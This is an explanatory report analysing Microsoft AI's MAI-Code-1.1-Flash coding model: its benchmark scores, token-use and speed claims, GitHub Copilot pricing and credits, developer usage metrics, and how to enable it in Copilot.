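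Terminal-Bench 2.1 has a different weakness. It is now easy for the best models, and the top score at Vals AI is 87.6%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, even Luna solved only 14.3% of the tasks. The score of 62.9% is therefore evidence of performance on moderately difficult command-line work, but it is little evidence of performance on the hardest kind.

### From a request or a screenshot to a web app

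A web app is a website that does something, such as taking bookings. If a user asks, "Make a page where customers can book a table, and don't accept dates in the past", the model writes HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the behaviour, and a browser can open the result.

With a screenshot, the model also has to work out the layout, colours and text from a picture, which leaves out much of what it needs. A screenshot of a booking page shows a "Book" button but not what happens after a click, so the model has to guess unless the user explains. In Foundry's catalogue, Microsoft AI advertises the model's ability to turn screenshots, diagrams and designs into prototypes.

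| Test | Input | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2WebApp (internal) | Text | 74.1% | 11.5% | 58.3% |
| ScreenShot2WebApp (internal) | Image | 42.1% | 10.0% | 39.3% |
| Vision2Web Level 3 (public) | Images and text | 11.5% | 13.7% | 10.1% |

The model's best result is on Text2WebApp, which Microsoft lists under vision although the test doesn't involve images. The June model could have been tested on it too, but Microsoft gives no score for it, so the result doesn't show an improvement over that model.

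Microsoft wrote the first two tests and has not published the tasks, their number or the grading method. The 15.8-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini on Text2WebApp would be convincing with as few as 70 tasks, but the 2.8-point lead on ScreenShot2WebApp would need about 2,400, and few benchmarks of this kind are close to that size. The ScreenShot2WebApp results, the only internal ones that involve images, are best read as a tie in which both models fail more often than they succeed.

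### The public test is close to a three-way tie

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a public test from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. At Level 3, the hardest level, the model has to build a full-stack website, meaning the pages visitors see and the server and database behind them. This level has 27 tasks, each with a written list of requirements and, on average, between eight and nine images of how the pages should look.

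To grade a site, the testers start it and have an AI agent click through it. A site that doesn't start within ten minutes fails. The agent runs about 28 checks per site, such as whether a user can log in or whether a saved entry is still there later. People re-examined 250 of the agent's verdicts to test its accuracy and agreed with 87% of them. A second AI model compares the pages with the images.

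Haiku 4.5 has the highest of the three scores Microsoft reports, but the test doesn't clearly show that it is better than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The scores can't be percentages of websites finished, because 11.5% of 27 is 3.1, which isn't a whole number. They are probably averages of partial marks, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the marks cover function, appearance or both. If marks for individual sites had a standard deviation of 15 points, each average would have a standard error of about 3 points, more than the 2.2-point gap between first and second place.

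All three scores are low. He et al. averaged the marks for function and appearance and got 48.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 in one harness and 43.7 in another. GPT-5 scored 34.1 and 16.5 in the same harnesses, so a poorly suited harness can halve a model's score. Weaker models often left out pages or produced sites that crashed or never started, while stronger ones usually built most of the site but made mistakes such as failing to save data. None of the small models in Microsoft's test is a sensible choice for building a complete website unaided.

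### Why did Haiku 4.5 score so badly?

Haiku 4.5 passed only 11.5% of Text2WebApp and 10.0% of ScreenShot2WebApp. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain these scores, because the same model was slightly ahead on Vision2Web, which has much more demanding tasks, and level with Microsoft's June model on Artifacts Bench. It also passed about half of Terminal-Bench in the same harness.

Haiku may have hit a token limit. It averaged 60,000 tokens on Text2WebApp, more than three times as many as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. If Microsoft cut off attempts at around 64,000 tokens, a common limit, many of Haiku's apps would have ended in the middle of a file. This explanation fits Text2WebApp better than ScreenShot2WebApp, where Haiku averaged about 34,000 tokens.

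A harness problem could explain both results, since rejected file edits use tokens without producing anything that works. But Haiku performed adequately in Copilot on the other tests, so the problem would have to be specific to these tasks, such as a difficulty with creating a large new file instead of editing an existing one.

The grading may also have favoured a particular way of delivering the app. For example, a test that opens `index.html` in the main folder would fail a working app that Haiku had put in a subfolder. Microsoft's model could have learned the expected arrangement if its training included similar tasks. A few complete records of Haiku's attempts would probably settle the matter, but Microsoft has released none. Until it does, the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini is the better one to use, and the claim that Microsoft's model is six times as good as Haiku at building web apps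 is too poorly supported to repeat.

### How to test the model on your own code

The usual sources of independent results have none for these models. Vals AI's table for Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 76 entries, but neither it nor Snorkel AI's table includes a Microsoft model. Vals AI has since stopped running that test on new models. A company with its own code would learn more from a small private trial than from any of the figures above, and the trial would take a few days to set up.

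The format of a Terminal-Bench task is a good template. Each task has a written instruction, a container to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

1. **Choose 30 to 50 bugs that your team has already fixed.** Take only fixes made after 11 August 2026, the day the model was released, so that they can't have been in its training data. Include the languages and kinds of work that matter to you, and don't pick only the easy ones.
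2. **Rebuild the starting point.** For each bug, restore the code from just before the fix and delete the later history, so that the model can't look up the answer. Use the original bug report as the instruction, after removing any hints about the solution.
3. **Check the tests.** Keep them where the model can't see or change them. They should fail on the old code and pass with your team's fix. Remove any test that depends on a name or detail the report doesn't mention.
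4. **Run at least two models in the harness you will really use.** In Copilot, select each model by name instead of letting Copilot choose. Give every model the same instructions and time limit. If you plan to use Foundry, test with your own harness. If you plan to run the compressed version on your own computers, test that version, since Microsoft AI calls its accuracy "comparable" but gives no scores.
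5. **Make three attempts per task, each in a fresh container.** Count a task as solved if at least two attempts pass. Teams that are comfortable with the command line can automate this with Harbor, the tool that runs Terminal-Bench, where the option `-k 3` asks for three attempts.
6. **Compare the models task by task.** Ignore the tasks that both solved or both failed. If ten tasks remain, one model should win at least nine of them before you call it better. With 20 remaining, it should win at least 15. If the split is closer than that, choose on price or speed.
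7. **Have a programmer read the changes that passed,** without knowing which model wrote them. Code can pass every test and still be something your team would refuse to merge.

To test with screenshots, you can ask each model to rebuild about ten of your own pages. It helps to give the image files descriptive names first, because the models that He and colleagues studied relied heavily on file names to decide which picture went where. You can then click every button, follow every link, and view the results at phone width as well as on a desktop, since even the best models in that study did worse on small screens.

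## Working out the gain in speed and the cost of a task

Microsoft AI claims that, in Copilot, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash streams tokens 25% faster than the June model, uses 25% fewer tokens per task, and is sold at a quarter of the price. The actual price cut is 73%, slightly less than the 75% claimed. The token claim is close to the published figures on one test but wrong on the other. No published measurement supports the speed claim, and the time saved by faster streaming depends on how many tokens the model writes.

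### Tokens fell on one test and rose on the other

In the August card, Microsoft gives an average token count beside each pass rate.

| Test | MAI-Code-1-Flash (June) | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 10,800 | 8,600 | −20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 14,200 | 17,000 | +20% |

These must be output tokens, the ones the model writes. Microsoft AI called them "solution tokens" in June, and the numbers are far too small to include what the model reads. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13.5 million Copilot sessions from the first week of June, found that a single call to a model in Copilot has about 68,000 tokens of input.

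Neither test shows a 25% fall. The claim may be a slip in arithmetic, because the announcement opens with a slightly different one, "25% greater token efficiency". On SWE-Bench Verified, 10,800 ÷ 8,600 is 1.26, so the new model gets through about 25% more tasks with the same number of tokens. That is the same as using 20% fewer tokens per task. The figure could also come from live use of Copilot, for which Microsoft AI has published no counts for the new model. (The production figures that Xu published for the June model are medians per conversation turn, so they can't fill the gap.)

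Even the 20% fall may not be due to the new model. The June model has exactly the same pass rate and token count on SWE-Bench Verified in both cards, so Microsoft probably copied its June result instead of running the test again. But Claude Haiku 4.5's count fell 23%, from 27,300 in Microsoft's June card to 20,900 in August, even though the model was the same. Something in the harness or the settings seems to have changed. If that change cut the new Microsoft model's count by the same proportion, it would explain the entire 20%. Microsoft AI's June claim of "up to 60% fewer tokens" than Haiku also drops to 48% with Haiku's August count.

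Microsoft did rerun the June model on Terminal-Bench, because the June card used an older version of the test. That makes it the fairer comparison, and it is the one where the token count rose. But the test has only 89 tasks, and token counts vary widely between attempts at the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each SWE-Bench Verified problem four times, and the most expensive attempt at a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

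If the counts vary so much from task to task that their standard deviation equals their mean, an average over 89 tasks has a standard error of about 11% (1 ÷ √89), and the change between two such averages has a standard error of about 15%. A rise of 20% could therefore easily be chance. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the change is about 6%, so the fall on SWE-Bench Verified is probably not chance.

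### Does "per completed task" mean solved or only finished?

Microsoft reports the average number of tokens "per completed task". A completed task could be one that the model solved, or just one that it stopped working on. The difference matters because failed attempts tend to use more tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of bugs that need changes in several places, found that OpenAI's Codex wrote 156% more tokens in failed repairs than in successful ones, and that another assistant, Qwen Code, wrote 38% more.

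If Microsoft averaged the token count over all attempts, dividing that average by the pass rate gives the number of tokens used per solved task, including those used in failed attempts.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified, average | Per solved task | Terminal-Bench 2.1, average | Per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 8,600 | 11,800 | 17,000 | 27,000 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 10,800 | 15,100 | 14,200 | 27,500 |
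| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20,900 | 29,900 | 25,500 | 51,600 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9,400 | 13,600 | 21,900 | 36,100 |

On Terminal-Bench, the new model wrote 20% more tokens per attempt but solved 22% more tasks, so the two models used almost the same number of tokens per solved task.

If Microsoft counted only solved tasks, the new model's average token use could have gone up just because it solved more of the hard ones. Suppose it solved the same 46 tasks as the June model, with the same 14,200 tokens each, plus ten more. Those ten would have to average about 30,000 tokens to bring the overall average to 17,000. That is plausible for tasks the older model couldn't solve, and it would mean the new model uses no more tokens on the tasks both can solve.

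So the Terminal-Bench figures don't show that the new model is wasteful on command-line tasks, but no reading of them supports a 25% saving there either.

### From tokens to seconds

The time a model spends writing is the number of tokens divided by the number it writes per second. If the June model wrote 10,000 tokens for a task at 100 tokens per second (an invented speed), it would take 100 seconds. At a speed 25% higher, the new model would write 125 tokens per second. It would finish the same task in 60 seconds if it needed only 7,500 tokens, and in 96 seconds if it needed 12,000.

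| Basis for the token count | Tokens, relative to June | Speed, relative to June | Writing time, relative to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI's claim | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.96 |

Together, the two claims imply a 40% cut in writing time. The Terminal-Bench figures imply a cut of only 4%, because the longer output offsets nearly all of the extra speed. Developers using the model for command-line work may therefore see better results without a noticeably shorter wait.

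All three rows rely on the 25% gain in speed. Microsoft AI doesn't give the tokens per second for either model, or the time of day or load at which it measured them. Both models use about 5 billion active parameters per token, so the extra speed probably comes from the software and hardware that run the model. A customer who gets the model through Foundry, or runs it on a different machine, may not get the same gain.

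Writing is also only part of the wait, because the model must first read its input and the harness must run the tools. Reading usually takes less time than writing. In benchmark runs described in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), models spent 91.0–98.6% of their own time writing and the rest reading. Live services add delays that a benchmark may not have. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex and Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. They estimate that a Codex user waited 3.1 seconds at each step before any output appeared. The median step produced 184 tokens, which take about three seconds to write at the median speed they measured. The delay therefore lasted about as long as the writing, and faster streaming does not shorten it.

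In the same sessions, running tools accounted for 59.8% of the total response time and the model for 41.0% (the shares add up to slightly more than 100%). The average request took 4.3 minutes, including 1.7 minutes for the model. Cutting the model's time by 40% would save about 41 seconds, or 16% of the wait, while cutting it by 4% would save about four seconds.

The average is a poor guide to a typical request, because a few slow commands, such as long test runs, make up most of the tool time. In the median request, the tools took only 0.3 seconds. Someone who asks short questions about code would therefore notice most of any gain in writing speed, while a user waiting on a ten-minute test suite would hardly notice it.

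### How Copilot has charged since June

Since 1 June 2026, GitHub has charged monthly subscribers and organisations by the token. It previously charged by the prompt, so a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub (2026) called that model "no longer sustainable" when it announced the change. According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, the company sets separate prices for new input, cached input and output, and converts the total into AI credits worth one cent each. Suggestions that appear as the programmer types use no credits on paid plans.

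Cached input exists because a language model retains nothing between calls. In the example of the shop with the wrong delivery dates, the harness might begin by sending 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the bug report, all of which are new input. The model replies with a short request to open a file. The harness then resends the whole conversation with the file's 3,000 tokens at the end. The provider has stored its processing of the first 20,000 tokens, so GitHub charges the cached price for them, which is a tenth of the full price, and counts only the additions as new.

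After ten calls, the customer has paid for the same 20,000 tokens ten times, once at the full price and nine times at the cached price. A session can use 400,000 tokens of cached input with a model whose context window holds 256,000, because the total counts the tokens from every call.

Some providers also charge extra for putting tokens into the cache. GitHub lists such a charge for Anthropic's models, but not for Microsoft's.

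### The list price fell by 73%

The June version of GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists the old model's prices. The new model's prices are from the November version and match the 73% reduction that GitHub announced in August.

| Price per million tokens | MAI-Code-1-Flash, June | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, August | An exact quarter of the June price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.75 | $0.20 | $0.1875 |
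| Cached input | $0.075 | $0.02 | $0.01875 |
| Output | $4.50 | $1.20 | $1.125 |

Each August price is 26.7% of the June price. Microsoft AI rounds this down to "one quarter of the price", but customers pay about 7% more than an exact quarter. Because all three prices fell by the same proportion, a session with the same token counts costs 73.3% less, whatever its mix of input and output.

Take a session of ten calls that uses 400,000 tokens of cached input, 60,000 of new input and 10,000 of output.

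| Part of the session | Tokens | Cost in June | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 400,000 | $0.030 | $0.008 |
| New input | 60,000 | $0.045 | $0.012 |
| Output | 10,000 | $0.045 | $0.012 |
| Total | 470,000 | $0.120 | $0.032 |

The session cost 12 credits ($0.12) in June and costs 3.2 credits ($0.032) now. It would cost $0.0296 with 20% less output, as on SWE-Bench Verified, or $0.0344 with 20% more, as on Terminal-Bench. The difference between those two costs is about half a cent, while the price cut saves almost nine cents. "A quarter of the cost" is right for this session if output falls by 20%, since $0.0296 is 24.7% of $0.12.

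This calculation changes only the output token count. If a model produces more output because it takes more steps, it also processes the conversation more times, which increases the input. If all three token counts rose by 20%, the session would cost $0.0384, still 68% below the June price.

### Real sessions contain even less output

Output makes up 37.5% of the cost of the worked session, but its share seems to be smaller in real use. Liu and colleagues found that the average Copilot turn (one user prompt and everything the model does in response) had 582,500 input tokens, of which 545,300 were cached, and 4,000 output tokens. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, in which the models read 260 cached tokens for every token they wrote. The table applies the August prices to both studies' figures.

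| Usage | Output's share of the cost | Effect of 20% more or less output |
|---|---|---|
| Worked session | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| Average Copilot turn | 21% | 4% |
| One engineer's ten weeks | 13% | 3% |

At these prices, the average Copilot turn would cost 2.3 cents, so the worked session is a reasonable size for a fairly demanding request. The Copilot output figure is uncertain because it leaves out reasoning tokens, which would raise it, and because the study's totals imply only about 400 output tokens per turn, not 4,000. The people in both studies also used a range of models, most of them larger than Microsoft's. But Zhu and colleagues found a similar result using Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices, with output making up 11.2% of the cost and rereading the context 59.5%. The number of output tokens therefore mostly affects speed and has little effect on cost.

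### A pause can cost more than a longer answer

Providers keep the cache for a limited time. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives the usual limit as 5 to 10 minutes without activity, and sometimes up to an hour. After that, the next call must process the whole conversation again at the full input price. Microsoft has extended the limit to 24 hours for some OpenAI models in Visual Studio Code, but has not published the limit for its own models.

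Suppose the user in the worked session takes a break when the conversation has reached 80,000 tokens, and the cache expires. Those 80,000 tokens then cost $0.20 per million instead of $0.02, which adds $0.0144 and brings the session to $0.0464. This 45% increase is six times what 20% more output would have added.

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern across Copilot. On average, 90% of the input came from the cache within a turn, 55% when the user returned with a new prompt, and 8% after a change of model. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* therefore advises users not to switch models, reasoning levels or tools mid-session, and to start a new session for a new task. Starting a new session helps because conversations grow. In the engineer's longer sessions, the average call near the end read 5.3 times as many cached tokens as one near the beginning.

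Cutting too much from the conversation can make a task more expensive. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens returned by tools raised the cost by 6.8%, because the model took extra turns to look for the missing information.

### What the credits in a plan buy

According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, the $10 Copilot Pro plan includes 1,500 credits a month, the $39 Pro+ plan 7,000, and the $100 Max plan 20,000. Part of each allowance is a "flex allotment" that GitHub can change. On Pro, 1,500 credits would pay for 125 of the example sessions at the June price and 468 at the current one. Unused credits expire at the end of the month. To avoid paying more than the subscription price, a subscriber can set the budget for extra usage to $0 and turn on the option that stops usage at the limit.

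Business and Enterprise customers share one pool of credits across the organisation, worth $19 or $39 per user per month when GitHub announced the system. The larger allowances they received in June, July and August were promotional. A firm that judged the cost of Copilot by its summer bills may therefore find that the same work now exceeds its allowance, unless it has moved some of it to cheaper models.

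Paid subscribers get a further 10% off when they let Copilot choose the model (GitHub, *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task*, 2026). If Copilot chose MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the worked session would cost 2.9 credits instead of 3.2. If it chose a more expensive model, the session could cost many times more, even with the 10% discount.

### The 0.25× multiplier on older annual plans

People who already had an annual Copilot Pro or Pro+ plan on 1 June could keep the old system, which counts premium requests, until their plan ran out. The number of premium requests each prompt uses depends on the model, and for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash it is 0.25. Tool calls and the length of the answer don't affect the count.

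On GitHub's annual plans, each prompt to this model uses 0.25 of a premium request. Pro subscribers get 300 premium requests a month, enough for 1,200 prompts, and Pro+ subscribers get 1,500, enough for 6,000. Extra requests cost four cents each, so an extra prompt costs one cent. GitHub's *Model multipliers for annual plans* listed the June model at a promotional rate of 0.33 requests per prompt, so the reduction for these subscribers was 24%, much less than the 73% cut in the list price.

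The old system is cheaper for long autonomous jobs, and the new one for short exchanges. The worked session costs 3.2 cents when billed by the token. Under the old system, an annual subscriber who had used up the allowance would pay one cent for it if a single well-written prompt set off all ten calls, but five cents if it took five prompts.

The multiplier doesn't apply to monthly plans, so it isn't a further discount on their list price. It also stops applying when the annual plan ends. According to GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing (legacy)*, GitHub then moves the subscriber to the free plan, where people can't select MAI-Code-1.1-Flash by name. Subscribers can avoid this by switching to a paid monthly plan earlier, and they receive credit for the unused part of the year.

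## Reading the figures on how developers used the coding model

Microsoft AI calls benchmarks "useful guides" but treats use in Copilot as the real test of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. It says code survival rose 4% there and return visits rose 9%. It doesn't give the number of developers, the period or the baseline, though elsewhere in the announcement it compares the model with the June one. The announcement was published the day the rollout began, so the data probably come from a smaller trial before the release.

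The Visual Studio Code team's 29 July report on the June model, by Xu, shows how Microsoft produces such figures. It gives fairly good evidence that developers came back more often with that model than with either of two small rivals, but much weaker evidence that the model's code was better.

### Five measures of use

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to the shop's delivery dates. The model suggests three edits over three exchanges, and the developer accepts two, which contain 40 lines in total. After ten minutes of further editing, 36 of those lines are still there. When the developer makes a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history, 30 are left.

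| Measure | Xu's definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept rate | Share of suggestions that users accept | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Code survival | Share of AI-written code left after 10 minutes of active editing | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Commit survival | Share of AI-written code left at the commit | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Tokens per turn | Median number of tokens the model writes in one exchange | 1,200, if the three replies had 900, 1,200 and 3,000 |
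| Turns per commit | Median number of exchanges before a commit | 3, for this commit |

The example counts only accepted code. Xu's definitions don't specify whether rejected code also counts, but excluding it is the likelier reading because Visual Studio Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* describes the editor's own survival measurements as starting after acceptance.

### How the June model compared

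Xu's figures cover people who selected each model in the editor's chat window between 2 June and 24 July 2026. The figures are all relative to MAI-Code-1-Flash. Kimi K2.7 Code is a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept rate | −10% | −7% | +4% | −6% |
| Code survival | −2% | −3% | +3% | +4% |
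| Commit survival | −8% | −8% | +3% | +6% |
| Tokens per turn | −10% | +7% | +67% | +94% |
| Turns per commit | +28% | +17% | +17% | +11% |

Microsoft's model beat both small rivals on survival and acceptance. Luna beat Microsoft's model on all three measures, and Kimi beat it on survival, but both wrote far more. Multiplying median tokens per turn by median turns per commit gives a rough estimate of the tokens each model wrote per commit, since medians don't multiply exactly. By this estimate, Haiku wrote 15% more than Microsoft's model, GPT-5.4 mini 25% more, Luna 95% more and Kimi 115% more.

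Xu gives no absolute rates and doesn't say whether the differences are relative or in percentage points. If 70% of the code from Microsoft's model lasted until the commit, Haiku's figure would be 64.4% if the difference is relative, or 62% if it is in percentage points.

On the same day, Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Optimizing the frontier* that the model had a 10% higher accept rate and 10% lower median token use than both small rivals. Xu's table doesn't support the token claim, since Haiku produced 10% fewer tokens per turn. Suleyman's token figure more closely matches a separate trial that Xu also reports.

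### The trouble with letting developers choose

Two models' figures can differ because different developers chose them or gave them different work. Suppose two models are equally good, and 90% of the code from each survives on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. If developers give the first model 80% easy tasks, its overall survival rate is 84%. If they give the second model 60% easy tasks, its rate is 78%. The second model's rate is 7% lower, a gap almost as large as Haiku's shortfall in commit survival.

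The models in Xu's table had different users. GitHub first offered the June model to a limited set of individual subscribers. According to GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise* (2026), companies got it on 26 June, and only if an administrator turned it on. The model therefore had no company customers for nearly half of the 53 days. If company developers work on older code and face stricter reviews, they may rewrite more of what any model gives them, which would lower the figures for rival models they already had access to.

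The bias could also favour Microsoft's model in comparisons with the larger ones. Developers may save their hardest problems for Luna, in which case Luna's true lead is bigger than 3%. Suleyman says millions of developers have used the June model, so chance is probably a minor problem, but more data wouldn't remove a bias that comes from developers choosing the model for easier work.

### The trial through automatic selection

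Xu's team also ran A/B trials, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. The team ran them through Auto, the Copilot setting that picks a model for the user, so developers' preferences couldn't affect which model they got.

GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) shows that, from May, Auto took the difficulty of the task into account, so it could have sent harder work to one model than to another. A fair comparison has to assign models at random among similar tasks, rather than rely on Auto's choices alone. Xu doesn't describe how models were assigned, but an A/B trial normally means random assignment.

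| Relative to MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Turns started by the user | −5% | No statistically significant difference |
| Two-day repeat use | −11% | −6% |
| Four-day repeat use | −37% | −13% |
| Total tokens | +11% | +13% |

This is the best evidence in the report, and it favours Microsoft's model. However, Xu reverses the comparisons without recalculating the percentages. If Haiku's two-day return rate is 11% lower, users of Microsoft's model were 12% more likely to return, not the 11% Xu gives. Microsoft's model used 10% fewer tokens than Haiku and about 12% fewer than GPT-5.4 mini, while Xu gives 11% and 13%.

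The 37% gap is harder to interpret. Xu describes the two-day figure as the chance of returning within two days. If 30 in 100 users of Microsoft's model returned within two days and 45 within four, Haiku's figures would be about 27 and 28. Only one more Haiku user would then have come back on the third or fourth day, compared with 15 for Microsoft's model, which is hard to believe. The four-day figure may instead count people who used Copilot on four separate days, in which case it would measure habit.

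The token results also seem to contradict the earlier table, where Haiku wrote fewer tokens per turn. This may be because total tokens include what the model reads, or everything a person used over the whole trial. Turns are also hard to interpret, because Xu treats more turns per commit as a sign of inefficiency but more turns in the trial as a sign of engagement. A developer who has to ask three times for the same fix raises both counts.

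Xu reports no survival or accept rates from the trial, so the claims about code quality still depend on data from developers who picked their own model. The trial also left out Luna and Kimi. Users could see the model's name by hovering over a reply, so the trial wasn't blind.

The 9% rise in return visits is good evidence that people liked the new version better if it comes from a trial like this one. But if Microsoft AI compared August's users with June's, the price cut or the new ability to read images could explain the rise. According to GitHub, Free and Student users got the new model only through Auto, so their return visits don't show that they preferred it.

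### Good, trivial or unread?

Code often survives because it works. It can also survive because there was little to get wrong, as in adding a comment or renaming a variable, or because the developer never read it properly. Suppose a model's fix for the delivery dates works in August but fails when the clocks change in October. If the developer skims the edit and commits it, the model still gets a perfect survival score.

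Developers may also remove good code, for example by deleting a script they no longer need or rewriting a correct function to match the project's style.

Ten minutes also gives developers little time to find a fault. Haiku's shortfall grew from 2% after ten minutes to 8% at the commit, and GPT-5.4 mini's grew from 3% to 8%, so most of the difference between the small models appeared only at the commit. If Microsoft AI's 4% is the ten-minute figure, as the name "code survival" suggests, it excludes much of what happens before a commit.

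If survival counts only accepted code, users can also raise a model's survival rate by rejecting its weaker suggestions. This may be why Kimi's code survived more often although users accepted fewer of its suggestions. Multiplying the accept rate by commit survival gives a rough estimate of how much of each model's output ends up in a commit. On that basis, Kimi is level with Microsoft's June model, Luna is 7% ahead of it, GPT-5.4 mini is 14% behind and Haiku is 17% behind.

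The code survival figures probably come from different users and different months, so a 4% gain could reflect slightly better code or slightly easier requests. If the figures are comparable, the gain would put MAI-Code-1.1-Flash level with Kimi and just above Luna, which would be remarkable for a model with 5 billion active parameters.

Random assignment would solve the problem of easy requests by spreading them evenly across models. It wouldn't fully solve the problem of unread code, because a model's style affects how closely people read. A developer is more likely to check a 40-line change than a 400-line one, so developers may miss more mistakes from a model that writes long changes.

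### What a team should log

After testing a model on old bugs to see whether it can do the work, a team can log live use to see whether it keeps the results. Visual Studio Code can export much of this data through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. The export is off by default, and it leaves out prompts and replies unless someone turns on a separate setting to include them.

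| What to log | Where to get it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | Visual Studio Code | They may differ when Auto is on |
| Edits accepted and rejected | Visual Studio Code | High survival may hide many rejections |
| Survival after acceptance | Visual Studio Code | Shows early rewriting |
| Survival at the commit and 30 days later | Project history | Catches faults that take time to appear |
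| Type of task and lines changed | A label from the developer; project history | Separates trivial work from hard work |
| Test results, and whether a colleague reviewed the change | Test system; pull request | Helps identify unread code |
| Later reversals and bug fixes | Project history; bug tracker | Shows which surviving code was bad |
| New input, cached input and output tokens | Visual Studio Code | Gives the cost |

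Visual Studio Code offers two survival scores, both from 0 to 1. One measures how similar the current text is to what the model wrote, by comparing runs of four units. The other, called "no-revert", appears to measure whether the developer has put the old code back. A team should pick one before it starts. The editor counts each call to the model as a turn, whereas Xu counts each exchange with the user, so one request that sets off ten calls is ten turns by the editor's count and one by Xu's.

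The team should assign each task to a model at random, for instance by tossing a coin at the start of a session. If a developer gives up on that model and switches, the task should still count under the first one, because otherwise the first model's record will leave out its worst failures.

Detecting a small difference between models takes many tasks. If 80% of the code survives on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, a relative gain of 4% is 3.2 points. A team would need about 700 tasks per model for that gap to be twice its standard error. Ten developers who each do five tasks a day would take 28 working days to finish the 1,400 tasks for two models. A smaller team can still detect large differences, such as one model needing twice as many corrections.

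Both models should run during the same weeks, because the way usage is counted can change. GitHub's *lines of code metrics* warns that older editor versions may not report any data and that definitions may shift. Before July, Copilot's command-line program always reported zero suggested lines, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026). Newer versions also stopped counting some edits twice. A team comparing its June and August totals could mistake these corrections for a change in the model.

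### What developers wrote about the June model

GitHub opened a discussion thread for each release. Comments on the June model apply to the August one only where the model hasn't changed, and few of them are about quality. Of the 23 top-level comments in the June thread, only four describe using the model. Most of the others ask when it will reach business accounts or other editors.

Two of the four are short. One user found that the model made "a lot of mistakes" even on small tasks. Another thought it was good but preferred Haiku, because the June model couldn't read images and so couldn't help check changes to a web page. The August version can read images.

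After using the model for a few days, a third user praised its speed, accuracy and ability to follow instructions, but said it skipped parts of a task when the prompt was too complex or the session too long. This user kept sessions short, which suits a model that Microsoft recommends for lightweight work.

The fourth ran a small test on a C++ project, giving three moderately difficult tasks to Microsoft's model and to DeepSeek V4 Flash. At first, Microsoft's model didn't follow the required version of the language or the project's coding style. Small changes to the instructions fixed both problems, and the two models then produced the same logic on all three tasks. Microsoft's model was fast but cost more per task than DeepSeek's at the June price, so the cost comparison is out of date. The user had also written special instructions for each model and warned that people who use Copilot without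 them might get worse results.

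## Switching the coding model on in Copilot, or running it locally

Most people can use MAI-Code-1.1-Flash without installing anything, because it is one of the models in GitHub Copilot. Firms can also deploy it in Foundry. Since 7 October 2026, people with a large enough computer have been able to download a compressed version and run it themselves.

### Getting the model in Copilot

The steps depend on the plan, according to GitHub.

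| Copilot plan | Access | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Student | Automatic selection only | Choose Auto; Copilot decides when to use the model |
| Pro, Pro+, Max | By name or through Auto | Pick it from the model menu |
| Business, Enterprise | By name or through Auto, once an administrator allows it | Ask the administrator to enable the MAI-Code-1.1-Flash policy, which is off by default |

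Copilot's model menu includes MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, the JetBrains editors, Eclipse, Xcode, the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program, GitHub Mobile, the chat on GitHub's website, and the cloud agent, which runs tasks on GitHub's servers.

The model card contradicts itself about command-line support. Microsoft writes in one paragraph that support is "planned for a later rollout" and in another that the model is available in all Copilot clients. GitHub's list is more reliable because GitHub runs Copilot and announced the list with the release. The "later rollout" line is one of the outdated lines left over from the June card.

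### Moving from the June model

GitHub gave customers 30 days to switch. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash* set 10 September 2026 as the date when the June model would leave every part of Copilot, and named the August model as the replacement. Administrators didn't have to remove the old model, but some had to allow the new one:

1. Open the model policies in Copilot's settings and enable MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.
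2. Check your own Copilot settings to confirm that the policy is on.
3. Look for the model in the chat menu in Visual Studio Code and on GitHub's website.
4. Search scripts and integrations for the name MAI-Code-1-Flash and replace it.

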